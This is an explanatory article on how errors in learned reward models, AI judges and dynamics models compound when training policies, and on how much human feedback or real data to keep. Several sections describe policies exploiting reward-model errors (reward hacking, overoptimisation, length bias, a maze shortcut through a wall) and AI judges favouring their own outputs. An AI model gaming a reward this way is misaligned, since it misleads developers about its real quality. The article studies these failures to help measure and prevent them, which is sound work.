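# Training policies on learned reward models and AI feedback: how errors compound and how much human feedback to keep

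## Policies, reward models and synthetic labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the system to get high scores from that model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI system makes the comparisons. Developers use both methods mainly on language models, to turn them from predictors of the next piece of text into assistants that answer questions.

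Training uses a second model because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of trial and error, and paying people to watch all of it would cost too much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots while people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. A learned model supplied the reward for the rest. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per choice, and each task required between half an hour and five hours of their time.

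The *policy* is the system being trained. For a language model, it is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The *true reward* is how good an output is by the standard the training is meant to serve. That standard is usually human judgement after careful thought, because a person who chooses in three seconds might choose differently after checking the facts.

### One prompt through the pipeline

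*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the responses of 21 language models. One person asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was true as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

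That choice is one comparison, and it doesn't record why the person made it. They may have liked the correct name, the extra length or the polite caution. A model fitted to thousands of such choices can learn to favor any of these features, though only the correct name has much to do with being right.

The model in question is the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a prediction of how good the response is. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a score. To fit the scores to comparisons they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

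P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, and r(x, A) is the score of A as a response to x. P(A beats B | x) is the probability that a judge who sees both responses picks A. exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the judge picks A with probability 50%. If A leads by one point, the probability is 73%, and if A leads by three points, it is 95%.

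Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss for this pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point above the Zuma answer, and 1.31 if it scores the Ramaphosa answer one point below.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula also assumes that all judges share one scale of quality and depart from it only by chance. Real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and they make mistakes even on easy pairs, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming that one answer in ten was random. The assumption is only approximate, so the fit is loose. *The Alignment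 Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models often agree with the human choice on at most 60 to 75% of comparisons held out from fitting. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement among the people themselves, but it isn't clear that all of it does.

The last stage is the reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts probability towards the responses with high scores, in small steps. The quantity it tries to maximise is

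E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, y is a response that the policy writes to prompt x, and E(r(x, y)) is the average score over prompts and responses. The symbol π₀ stands for the *reference policy*, the policy at the start of reinforcement learning. The *KL divergence*, KL(π ‖ π₀), measures how far the policy has moved from it: sample responses from π, take log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) for each, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart, and a response that training has made twenty times as probable contributes about 3 nats to the average whenever it comes up. The developer chooses the positive number β, which sets the price of moving.

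This objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give in their survey:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by exp(score/β), then divides by Z(x) so that they sum to one. A point added to the score by mistake therefore raises an answer's probability as much as a point the answer deserves. Suppose the reward model overrates polite caution by one point, and β is 0.2. If two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy makes the cautious one exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the other. At β = 1 the factor is 2.7.

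According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 using about 10,000 examples of good answers to imitate, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Later recipes have many stages and repetitions, but they still contain these parts.

### Where a model can take a person's place

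The most familiar use of AI feedback is labelling. An *AI judge* is a language model prompted or trained to compare or score outputs in place of a person. A *synthetic label* is a comparison or score from an AI judge or a reward model. The fitting procedure is the same as with human labels, but it estimates the probability that the judge prefers one output to another, rather than the probability that a person does. The term RLAIF comes from Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 in which a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two responses.

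Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI comparison less than a cent. Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, and synthetic labels are the reverse. If that is right, price per label is a poor guide to value, because collecting more labels averages out noise but does not reduce bias. A judge that favours long answers will still favour them after a million comparisons. It helps to track the *disagreement rate*, which is the share of comparisons on which the AI judge and the human label differ, and the *human share*, which is the fraction of training labels that come from people.

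Even in ordinary RLHF, a model also replaces people during training. People label comparisons at an earlier stage, but the reward model scores the responses that the policy writes as it trains, and no person reads most of them. *Imagined feedback* is feedback on the policy's outputs that comes from a learned model and that no person has checked. Even in a run with a human share of 100%, almost all the feedback during reinforcement learning can therefore be imagined.

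Some developers skip the reward model at this point and have an AI judge score responses against a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. It has hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer principles, such as engaging language. A judge is unlikely to miscount the artefacts, but the softer principles leave as much room for error as any reward model does.

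Human evaluation of the finished policy is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks have a language model choose between the responses of two policies. Lambert and Calandra argue that the reward model, the policy and the evaluation are built separately, and that developers assume without proof that progress on one means progress on the others. They call the resulting gap objective mismatch. An AI judge can hide this gap. If similar judges label the data, score the training responses and evaluate the result, a policy that has learned their shared bias toward long responses will score highly. Several studies cited in Lambert's textbook found that language models also tend to rate their own responses above those of other models.

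### Imagined rollouts and imagined feedback

Robotics and game-playing researchers faced the same difficulty earlier, in model-based reinforcement learning. Real experience is hard to collect there too, so the system learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and action. The policy can then train on these predictions. An *imagined rollout* is a sequence of steps generated by the dynamics model instead of the real environment, and the *rollout length* is the number of steps in it.

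A policy can learn to exploit errors in the dynamics model. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) describe a maze in which the valid route to the goal takes seven steps, but a faulty dynamics model lets the policy pass through a wall and arrive in three. Because training rewards short routes, it teaches the policy to go through the wall. They point out that asking people which route is better at the task may not help, since the three-step route looks better, and that people need to be asked which route is physically realistic.

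*Exploitation* occurs when a policy gains learned reward through the reward model's errors. Selection alone can cause it. If a hundred responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring response will score on average about 2.5 points above its true worth. This can happen even if the reward model is right on average over the hundred, because training favors the responses with the highest scores.

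In both settings, a learned model supplements real data that is hard to collect in large amounts. A human label corresponds to a step in the real environment, and a synthetic label to a step simulated by a learned model. In both, optimisation also moves the policy away from the data on which the learned model was accurate. This causes *distribution shift*, a difference between the outputs the model was trained on and those it now scores. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is only limited evidence that the model will score the new outputs accurately, because those comparisons come from the old distribution.

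*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes the parallel between dynamics models and reward models. Two dynamics models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and two reward functions are "hackable" under the same condition. The paper proves that whenever policies can vary continuously, two dynamics models must be exploitable unless they rank all policies alike or one of them rates all policies the same. Skalse and colleagues' 2022 result for reward functions follows as a special case. So an imperfect reward model will nearly always put some pair of policies in the wrong order. The theorem does not establish how large the mistake is or whether training will run into it, both of which a developer needs to know.

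The same paper shows a limit to this parallel. If only the immediate reward counts, a policy's value does not depend on the dynamics, so all dynamics models are equally good. This is the case in standard RLHF, where the policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the whole response, and the episode ends. A language model does write its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but adding a token to a text is a known operation, so there is no chain of predicted states in which one mistake can lead to the next. The reward model's error enters once per response, and its effect on the policy's measured value is its average over the responses the policy writes. Theorems about compounding errors in rollouts therefore do not apply to RLHF as they stand.

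### Three lengths over which reward error can build up

Reward error can still accumulate in RLHF, over the steps of an episode, over distance from the reference policy, and over rounds of retraining.

Reward errors can add up over the *steps in an episode*. Christiano and colleagues trained their policies on the sum of predicted rewards, so if a reward model overrates some state by a tenth of a point, a policy that stays there for a hundred steps gains ten undeserved points. Language models now also face multi-step episodes when they use tools. They alternate actions with observations and often receive a reward only at the end, which Lambert considers closer to classic reinforcement learning than to the single-response kind. If the tools are real, the observations are too, and the only learned error is in the reward. If a developer simulates the tools with another model, the observations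 can also be wrong, as they can with a dynamics model.

*Distance from the reference policy* matters even for a single response. As the KL divergence grows, the policy writes more responses of kinds that were rare or absent among the labelled comparisons, and the reward model's scores for them are less reliable. Beyond some point, learned reward still rises while true reward falls, which is called *overoptimisation*. Liu and colleagues list repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style as typical symptoms. Developers control this distance more directly than the other lengths, by setting β and deciding when to stop training.

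A *round* is one cycle of sampling from the policy, labelling, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Repeated rounds can reduce the reward model's errors or reinforce them. Christiano and colleagues ran sampling, labelling and fitting concurrently, and found that fresh comparisons of the policy's current behaviour kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, with the improvement levelling off after three. However, those simulations used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of the true reward. Fresh labels from an AI judge with a steady bias do not correct that bias, because each new round would fit the reward model to it again, on outputs that earlier rounds had already shifted towards it.

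Anyone who runs this kind of training has to decide how much a policy can learn from synthetic labels before collecting more human feedback. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning have long faced a similar decision about how many steps to simulate with a learned model before checking against the real environment.

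## Rollout length and the share of real data in model-based reinforcement learning

A developer who trains a policy on a learned dynamics model can limit the damage from the model's errors by keeping imagined rollouts short and mixing in real experience. Researchers worked out the theory and most of the rules of thumb for both methods between 2019 and 2021, mainly on simulated robots. Results since 2025 have overturned some of these rules, but the arithmetic behind them still holds.

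### Why dynamics errors compound and reward errors add up

A dynamics model bases its second prediction on its first. If it places a walking robot's foot slightly too far forward, its next prediction starts from a position the real robot never reached, and any new error adds to the old one.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a bound on the error in return. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), the *effective horizon*, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

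The bound measures error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let δ be the most that one prediction adds to this distance, averaged over the states that come up at that step, and let e(t) be the distance between the real and the imagined distribution of states after t steps. Both start from the same state, so e(0) = 0. Each step keeps the distance that has already built up and adds at most δ:

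e(t) ≤ e(t − 1) + δ, and therefore e(t) ≤ tδ

If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, a distance of tδ changes the expected reward at step t by at most 2 · r_max · tδ. Adding this up over all steps, with the discount, gives

error in return ≤ 2 · r_max · δ · Σ tγ^t = 2 · r_max · δ · γ / (1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because about 1/(1 − γ) steps count towards the return, and by a typical one of those steps the error has been growing for about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

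The effect of a reward error on the return grows more slowly with the horizon than that of a dynamics error. If the dynamics are exact, overrating one state does not change which state comes next, so a reward model that is wrong by at most ε at each step changes the return by at most ε · Σ γ^t = ε/(1 − γ). *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) expresses the return as the average reward over the states the policy visits, divided by 1 − γ, which gives the same bound. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step changes the return by at most one point. Halving the effective horizon halves this bound, but it cuts the bound for a dynamics error to about a quarter.

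Some bounds on dynamics error look linear too. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error by a discounted sum of one-step errors, multiplied by a constant for how sharply the estimated value can change between neighbouring states. Fan and Ramadge point out that the constant in a similar bound can grow in proportion to the effective horizon. The constant in the 2019 bound may therefore contain the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

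Theorem 4.1 of Janner and colleagues combines the model's error with the movement of the policy:

η[π] ≥ η̂[π] − [ 2γ · r_max · (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 · r_max · ε_π / (1 − γ) ]

Here η[π] is the policy's true return and η̂[π] is its return under the learned model. The model error ε_m covers the next state and the reward, in states that the data-collecting policy visited. The policy shift ε_π is the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the new policy's action probabilities and the data-collecting policy's. An update that raises the return under the model by more than the penalty in square brackets must also raise the true return.

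With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1, a model error of 1% and no policy shift, the penalty is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 198. The largest possible return is 100, so no improvement under the model can be large enough for the guarantee to apply. If the policy also shifts by 1%, the penalty is 598.

Part of this penalty comes from loose steps in the derivation. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor of 2 is unnecessary, and total variation distance cannot exceed 1 however many steps are taken. Correcting for both reduces the penalty for a 1% model error to about 63 points, which is still most of the return. Under the theorem as stated, the model error would have to be about 0.05% for a penalty of 10 points.

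### Branched rollouts

Errors compound over long chains of predictions, so Janner and colleagues shortened the chains. In their algorithm, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), the policy acts in the real environment and the program stores every step. The program refits the dynamics model to the stored steps, picks stored states at random, and simulates k steps from each of them with the current policy. These simulations are called *branched rollouts*. Even if the task lasts a thousand steps, no prediction is more than k steps from a real state. The idea goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, which corresponds to k = 1, and researchers still call such methods Dyna-style.

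The price is that the starting states are stale. They come from places where earlier policies went, and the current policy might rarely go there. A longer rollout carries the current policy further from the stale states but adds model error. Theorem 4.2 includes both effects:

η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2 · r_max · [ γ^(k+1) · ε_π / (1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2) · ε_π / (1 − γ) + k · (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ) ]

The parts that shrink with k combine into γ^k · ε_π / (1 − γ)². Lengthening the rollout from k to k + 1 steps therefore subtracts γ^k · ε_π / (1 − γ) from the sum in brackets and adds (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ). The amount subtracted is never more than ε_π / (1 − γ), and the amount added is at least twice that. So the penalty is always smallest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

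The culprit is the term 2ε_π, which assumes the worst about how the model copes with a policy it has not seen. To find out how it does cope, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, let the policy go on learning, and measured the model's error on each later version without retraining it. The error rose as the policy moved away, but it rose more slowly for models that had more training data. Theorem 4.3 replaces the worst-case assumption with ε_m′, the model's error under the current policy:

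η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2 · r_max · [ γ^(k+1) · ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ^k · ε_π / (1 − γ) + k · ε_m′ / (1 − γ) ]

An extra step now saves γ^k · ε_π / (1 − γ) and costs ε_m′ / (1 − γ), so it is worth taking as long as γ^k · ε_π is larger than ε_m′. The best length is where the two are equal:

γ^k = ε_m′ / ε_π

k = ln(ε_π / ε_m′) / (−ln γ) ≈ ln(ε_π / ε_m′) / (1 − γ)

The last step uses the approximation −ln γ ≈ 1 − γ, which holds when γ is close to 1. With a policy shift of 0.1, a model error of 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the best rollout length is ln 2 / 0.01, or about 69 steps. It is about 230 steps if the model error is 0.01, and about 11 if the error is 0.09. The best length is zero once the model error reaches the policy shift.

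This theorem doesn't justify setting a rollout length of 69. The penalty is about 1,690 points at k = 69 and 2,000 at k = 0, while the largest possible return is 100, so the theorem ranks the lengths but guarantees nothing at any of them. It is useful for comparing two measurable quantities, the model's error on what the policy does now and how far the policy has moved from its data.

Fan and Ramadge have two objections to Theorem 4.3. It favours very long rollouts when the model is nearly perfect, which they find hard to reconcile with errors that accumulate over a rollout. It also applies only to environments with random transitions, while the MBPO experiments used deterministic simulators. The second objection seems more serious, because in a deterministic environment even a slightly wrong prediction is at total variation distance 1 from the true next state, so ε_m′ is not small for any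 realistic model. In their own analysis, which covers both kinds of environment, the error from branched rollouts always grows with their expected length.

### What the Hopper experiments found

Janner and colleagues tested rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. The best schedule kept the length at 1 for about the first 20,000 real steps, then raised it steadily to 15 by about step 100,000. A fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. With 200-step rollouts, the model's predictions were still reasonably accurate, but the policy learned less well than with shorter rollouts. With 500-step rollouts, the predictions were too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively.

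Even a single imagined step is useful because it estimates what would have happened had the current policy acted in a given state, while the stored data records only what happened when an earlier policy acted there. With 400 imagined rollouts per real step, the program can also update the policy 20 to 40 times per real step without overfitting to a small stock of real data. MBPO updates the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that can also run on real data alone. When Janner and colleagues ran SAC without a model but with a similar number of updates, it learned only slightly faster than usual. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million.

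For several years, the standard advice was to use short rollouts from real states. But in preliminary tests for *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lai, Shen and colleagues (2021) found that even two-step rollouts made MBPO perform worse on tasks built with a different physics simulator, PyBullet.

### Exploitation of dynamics models

The bounds above treat model error as accumulating regardless of what the policy does. But training also pushes the policy toward errors that raise its predicted reward, such as the shortcut through a wall that the faulty dynamics model allowed in the maze. Long rollouts create more opportunities for this, since each further step can take the policy deeper into regions where the model had little data and its predictions are close to guesses.

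The usual defence is an *ensemble*, a set of models that learn the same task from different samples of the data. Their predictions are similar where data is plentiful and tend to differ where it is scarce. MBPO trains seven networks and picks one at random for each imagined step. An action that works only because of one network's mistake will then usually fail, since another network is likely to make the next prediction.

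Janner and colleagues checked whether a trained Hopper policy was exploiting the model by comparing its returns under the model with its returns in the real simulator. The two were highly correlated. Across all their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas a policy that was exploiting the model would score higher under the model than in the simulator. They explain that short rollouts stay close to the real dynamics and leave the policy little to exploit. When they gave the model a recorded sequence of 450 hopping actions, its predictions gradually spread out and lost the rhythm of the hops, but the rollouts used to train policies were at most 15 steps long and ended before this happened.

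This is good evidence that MBPO's policies were not exploiting the model on these tasks. However, later experiments on the share of real data showed that underestimating returns is not necessarily safe.

### How much real data to mix in

MBPO draws 5% of each training batch from real steps and 95% from imagined ones. Lai and colleagues asked whether the real share should stay fixed. They derived a bound on how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible return. The bound includes the error from learning values from too few samples, which falls as the program adds imagined data, and the error from the model's mistakes, which rises. Both depend mainly on the real share divided by the number of real steps collected so far, and some value of this ratio is best. Since the number of real steps keeps growing, the real share should grow too. If 5% were right after 10,000 real steps,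 roughly 50% would be right after 100,000.

On this account, training should rely most on the model early, when the model is least accurate. At that stage the policy has so few real steps to learn from that it would overfit to them, so even mediocre model-generated data helps. Later, once there is enough real data, the model's errors are the larger problem.

To test the idea, Lai and colleagues trained a second reinforcement learning system to adjust MBPO's settings while it ran. On all six of their tasks, this controller raised the share of real data over the course of training, and the resulting policies beat those from the original settings. Much of the improvement remained on almost every task when the controller could adjust only the share of real data. On the tasks where it could also change the rollout length, it increased the length almost linearly, much as the hand-made schedule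 does. The comparison leaves out the controller's own training, which took many complete MBPO runs on the same task, with real returns as the reward. The experiment therefore supports raising the share of real data more than it supports this method as an efficient way to find a schedule.

All of this assumes that imagined data helps. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested that assumption by running MBPO on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. MBPO had become known for its results on OpenAI Gym, which has similar simulated robots and the same physics engine. They used one-step rollouts, which had matched the original results on Gym. On six of the 15 new tasks, MBPO's policy never became better than a random one, although SAC, which is MBPO without the imagined data, learned all six. (Their later work counts seven such failures.) On the others, MBPO learned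 more slowly than SAC or at best as fast.

They then varied the share of imagined data in each batch between zero, which is plain SAC, and MBPO's 95% on two of the failed tasks, in which a one-legged robot and a humanoid robot must learn to stand. The final return fell as the share of imagined data rose. On the humanoid, even the smallest amount severely hurt performance. Changing the model's size, learning rate and training schedule did not help in any of 441 runs.

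Next they replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so every imagined step was correct. The policy now improved on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of six tasks it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. They concluded that model error was only part of the problem.

In a follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of the remaining failure to two faults in how MBPO trains its model. First, the same network predicts the next state and the reward, and on the failed tasks the state values were so much larger that they dominated the training loss. The network hardly learned the reward and predicted values close to zero. Because 95% of each batch was model-generated, the policy learned mostly from these near-zero rewards. Second, the network predicted the change in state rather than the next state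 itself, which made its predictions far more uncertain on these tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil put states and rewards on a common scale and had the network predict the next state directly. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven failed tasks, but neither change was enough alone.

It is unclear why the repaired model can beat SAC when a perfect one often could not. Some of the gap may arise because the two tests cover partly different tasks. But the repaired version still used one-step rollouts and 95% imagined data, a share that had ruined training before the repair and now helped it. The effect of a given share of real data therefore depends on the model that generates the rest.

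The failure also shows a limit of ensembles. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried two variants of MBPO that use the model's own uncertainty to filter, penalise or reject imagined steps. Both failed on the standing humanoid until they received the same repair. Networks that share a design can share its faults, and when they do, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Here the model made the policy look worse than it was, which stopped learning as effectively as exploitation of the model's errors would have.

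### The case for long rollouts

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) argue that short rollouts can cause the overestimation they are supposed to prevent. Their method, NEUBAY, is for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed dataset and cannot act in the real environment.

The argument turns on a second learned component that the MBPO bounds leave out. A rollout of H steps usually ends before the task does, so the algorithm needs an estimate of everything that would have followed. It gets this from a *value function*, a network that predicts future return. The training target for a state is

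r̂(0) + γ · r̂(1) + … + γ^(H−1) · r̂(H−1) + γ^H · (estimated value of the last state)

where r̂(j) is the predicted reward at imagined step j. Value functions tend to overrate actions that the dataset does not contain, and offline there is no real experience to correct them. With γ = 0.99, the value estimate has a weight of 0.99 in a one-step rollout, 0.37 after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 500. Long rollouts therefore replace the errors of the value function with those of the dynamics model.

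This trade is worthwhile only if the model stays accurate. Ni and colleagues start each rollout from a real state, as MBPO does, but let it run to the end of the episode unless the members of a 100-model ensemble disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. They also normalise the model's internal features at each step, which keeps its predictions from exploding. On almost all the tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 steps, and on some tasks for at least 512.

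Stopping rollouts earlier made performance much worse. On a standard set of 12 locomotion datasets, the average score was 80.1 with the loosest stopping rule. It fell to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5 as the rule was tightened to the 99.9th, 99th and 90th percentiles of disagreement in the dataset. In the worst cases, the policy scored close to zero while its value function predicted high returns. Using an ensemble of five models instead of 100 gave an average of 65.9, a smaller drop than with the two strictest rules.

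NEUBAY is competitive overall but not the best method available. The strongest rival, which penalises actions outside the data, averaged 83.6 on the same 12 datasets. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 with moderate coverage, and 3 of 15 that covered only a narrow range of behaviour. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by checking performance in the real environment, which is common in this research but impossible for someone who has only the dataset. One setting was the share of real data. MBPO's 5% often did poorly, and the researchers recommend between 50% and 95%.

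The two sides disagree less than they appear to. An MBPO policy keeps acting in the real environment, so if its value function overrates an action, the policy will try it and the resulting data can correct the estimate. An offline policy collects no new data that could correct such errors. The Hopper experiment also used one fixed length for every starting state, while NEUBAY decides separately when to stop each rollout. This difference mattered in a 2019 experiment by Xiao and colleagues, which used a four-room maze and a model that was perfect in three rooms and wrong in the fourth. A fixed length made learning diverge, while a length that depended on the state did better than both the fixed length and learning without a model. The number of steps seems to matter less than whether the rollout stops before the model becomes unreliable.

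### Robots that train in learned simulators

By 2026 much of this research had moved to robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. Their dynamics models, usually called *world models*, predict images or compressed versions of them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists compounding error among the open problems and describes it as most acute where objects touch, because a small error in the timing of a contact can change everything after it.

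*WoVR* (2026) describes a form of exploitation that MBPO's short rollouts had mostly avoided. When an imagined rollout starts at the beginning of a task, errors build up until the model predicts success where the real robot would have failed, and training rewards the policy for that success. *WoVR* branches rollouts as MBPO does, but chooses the branch points more carefully, starting close to decisive moments such as when the gripper meets the object.

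Other 2026 results favour longer rollouts. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer imagined rollouts produced better policies throughout the range tested. The suggested reason is that the only reward was for completing the task, so a rollout that ended early often contained no information about success. The MBPO bounds do not account for this benefit, which can outweigh a good deal of model error.

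The model's design also affects how long rollouts can be before policies get worse. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ordinary one-step models with diffusion models that generate a whole sequence of states at once. Policies trained on the one-step models got worse as rollouts grew from one step to five, while those trained on whole sequences kept most of their performance at 31 steps. A model that predicts the whole sequence at once does not feed each prediction into the next, so the step-by-step argument for quadratic growth doesn't apply within the sequence. DreamerV3, which performs well on the DeepMind Control tasks, still predicts step by step. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the techniques that make its long rollouts workable include compressing large values and normalising returns.

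The newer experiments on the share of real data reached different results because they tested different things. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) kept the total at 200 recorded trajectories per task and replaced half of them with imagined ones. One policy's average score over four tasks fell slightly, from 0.731 to 0.694. However, the imagined trajectories replayed actions from real recordings, so the policy could not choose actions that led the model into errors. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) instead added imagined data to the real data, and the average success rate was 11% higher than with real data alone.

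A learned simulator can also be better for evaluating policies than for training them. *WoVR+* (2026) compares two policies on three tasks, with 120 runs each in the world model and on the real robot. Success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97, though over only six pairs. Training on the successful imagined trajectories helped, but the gain shrank when the starting positions varied. *DexTouch-WM* similarly reports that models that behaved alike as evaluators differed in how useful their data was for training.

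Several of these systems update the model as the policy trains. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that only a changed policy visits, and describes a method that feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the model. *WorldSample* (2026) continuously updates its model with new real rollouts and regulates how much synthetic data the policy uses as training progresses.

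### From dynamics models to reward models

Standard RLHF involves no predicted states, so errors can grow quadratically only when a language model works over many steps with simulated tools. With real tools, reward errors add up at most linearly.

Simulated tools are a larger risk than the reward model, even when the only reward comes at the end of the episode. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls, each simulated response has an error of 1% in total variation distance, and the final reward lies between 0 and 1. The simulation can then shift the expected reward by up to 0.5, while an error of 0.01 in the reward model shifts it by 0.01. To limit the simulation error, a developer could branch from states in the logs of real sessions and simulate only a few calls. But a short rollout may not reach the final reward, and training would then depend on a value function, which is prone to the overestimation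 that Ni and colleagues describe.

Theorem 4.3 suggests measuring ε_m′, the reward model's error on what the policy writes now, which requires people to judge some of those new responses. High accuracy on comparisons between the reference policy's responses corresponds only to a low ε_m, the error on old data. The theory of rollouts doesn't establish how fast reward error grows as the policy changes, so this has to be measured in experiments on reward models.

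The percentages for real data do not carry over to the human share of labels. MBPO uses real steps to fit the model and also puts them directly into the policy's training batches, whereas standard RLHF uses human labels only to fit the reward model. Real steps in a simulator are also correct, while human labels are noisy. The reasoning of Lai and colleagues may apply to human labels better than their numbers do. If it applies, synthetic labels are most useful when there are too few human labels to fit a reward model, and become less useful as human labels accumulate.

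The collapsed rewards that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found are the most direct warning, because there a learned reward failed. The collapse happened with one-step rollouts, so compounding did not cause it, and methods that relied on the model's own uncertainty did not prevent it. Plotting predicted rewards against real ones on stored data clearly showed the problem. The equivalent check for a language model is to compare the reward model's scores with fresh human judgements of the same responses. Agreement among several reward models trained on the same labels is not a substitute.

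## Choosing between human and AI labels

Policies trained on labels from two equally accurate judges can differ greatly if one judge's errors are random and the other's follow a pattern.

### How a label error reaches the policy

Suppose a careful judge would pick response A over response B with probability P. The actual judge makes the same choices, except that a random fraction q of the labels come out reversed. The probability that a label favours A is then

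P′ = (1 − q)P + q(1 − P) = (1 − 2q)P + q

If q is below one half, P′ is above 50% whenever P is, so the ranking stays the same. But A's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2q. The number of labels needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at q = 0.1, 2.8 times at q = 0.2 and 6.3 times at q = 0.3.

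The flips also compress the scores. A true lead of one point gives P = 73%. Flips at q = 0.2 reduce this to 64%, which a reward model fits with a lead of only 0.57 points. The learned lead cannot exceed ln((1 − q)/q), or 1.39 points, however large the true lead is. At β = 0.2, the 0.57-point lead leads the optimal policy to make the better of two responses that were equally likely before training 17 times as likely as the other, instead of 148 times. Random errors therefore make training change the policy less. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for this by including it in the loss, much as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that one answer in ten was random. If there are too few labels to average out the flips, the remaining noise becomes error in individual scores, which the policy can also exploit.

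Collecting more labels does not remove a systematic error. Suppose A is better than B by half a point, but B is longer, and the judge's bias toward length adds a full point to B's score. The judge then picks B 62% of the time, and more labels would only give a more precise estimate of this wrong figure. At β = 0.2, the policy makes B 12 times as likely as A, the reverse of the correct ratio. The bias also rewards extra length on every other prompt.

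An error counts as systematic only if it depends on something in the responses. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed pairs of summaries to Google's PaLM 2 models twice, swapping the order the second time. The smallest model chose the same position both times on 56% of pairs, and the largest on 18%. If the order is random, this position bias only adds random noise to the reward model's training data. Asked once per pair, the two models would behave as if they flipped 28% and 9% of labels at random, and would need about 5.2 and 1.5 times as many labels as they would without the bias. Lee and colleagues averaged the two orders, which removes most of the effect. If a developer always showed the newer policy's response first, the bias would become systematic.

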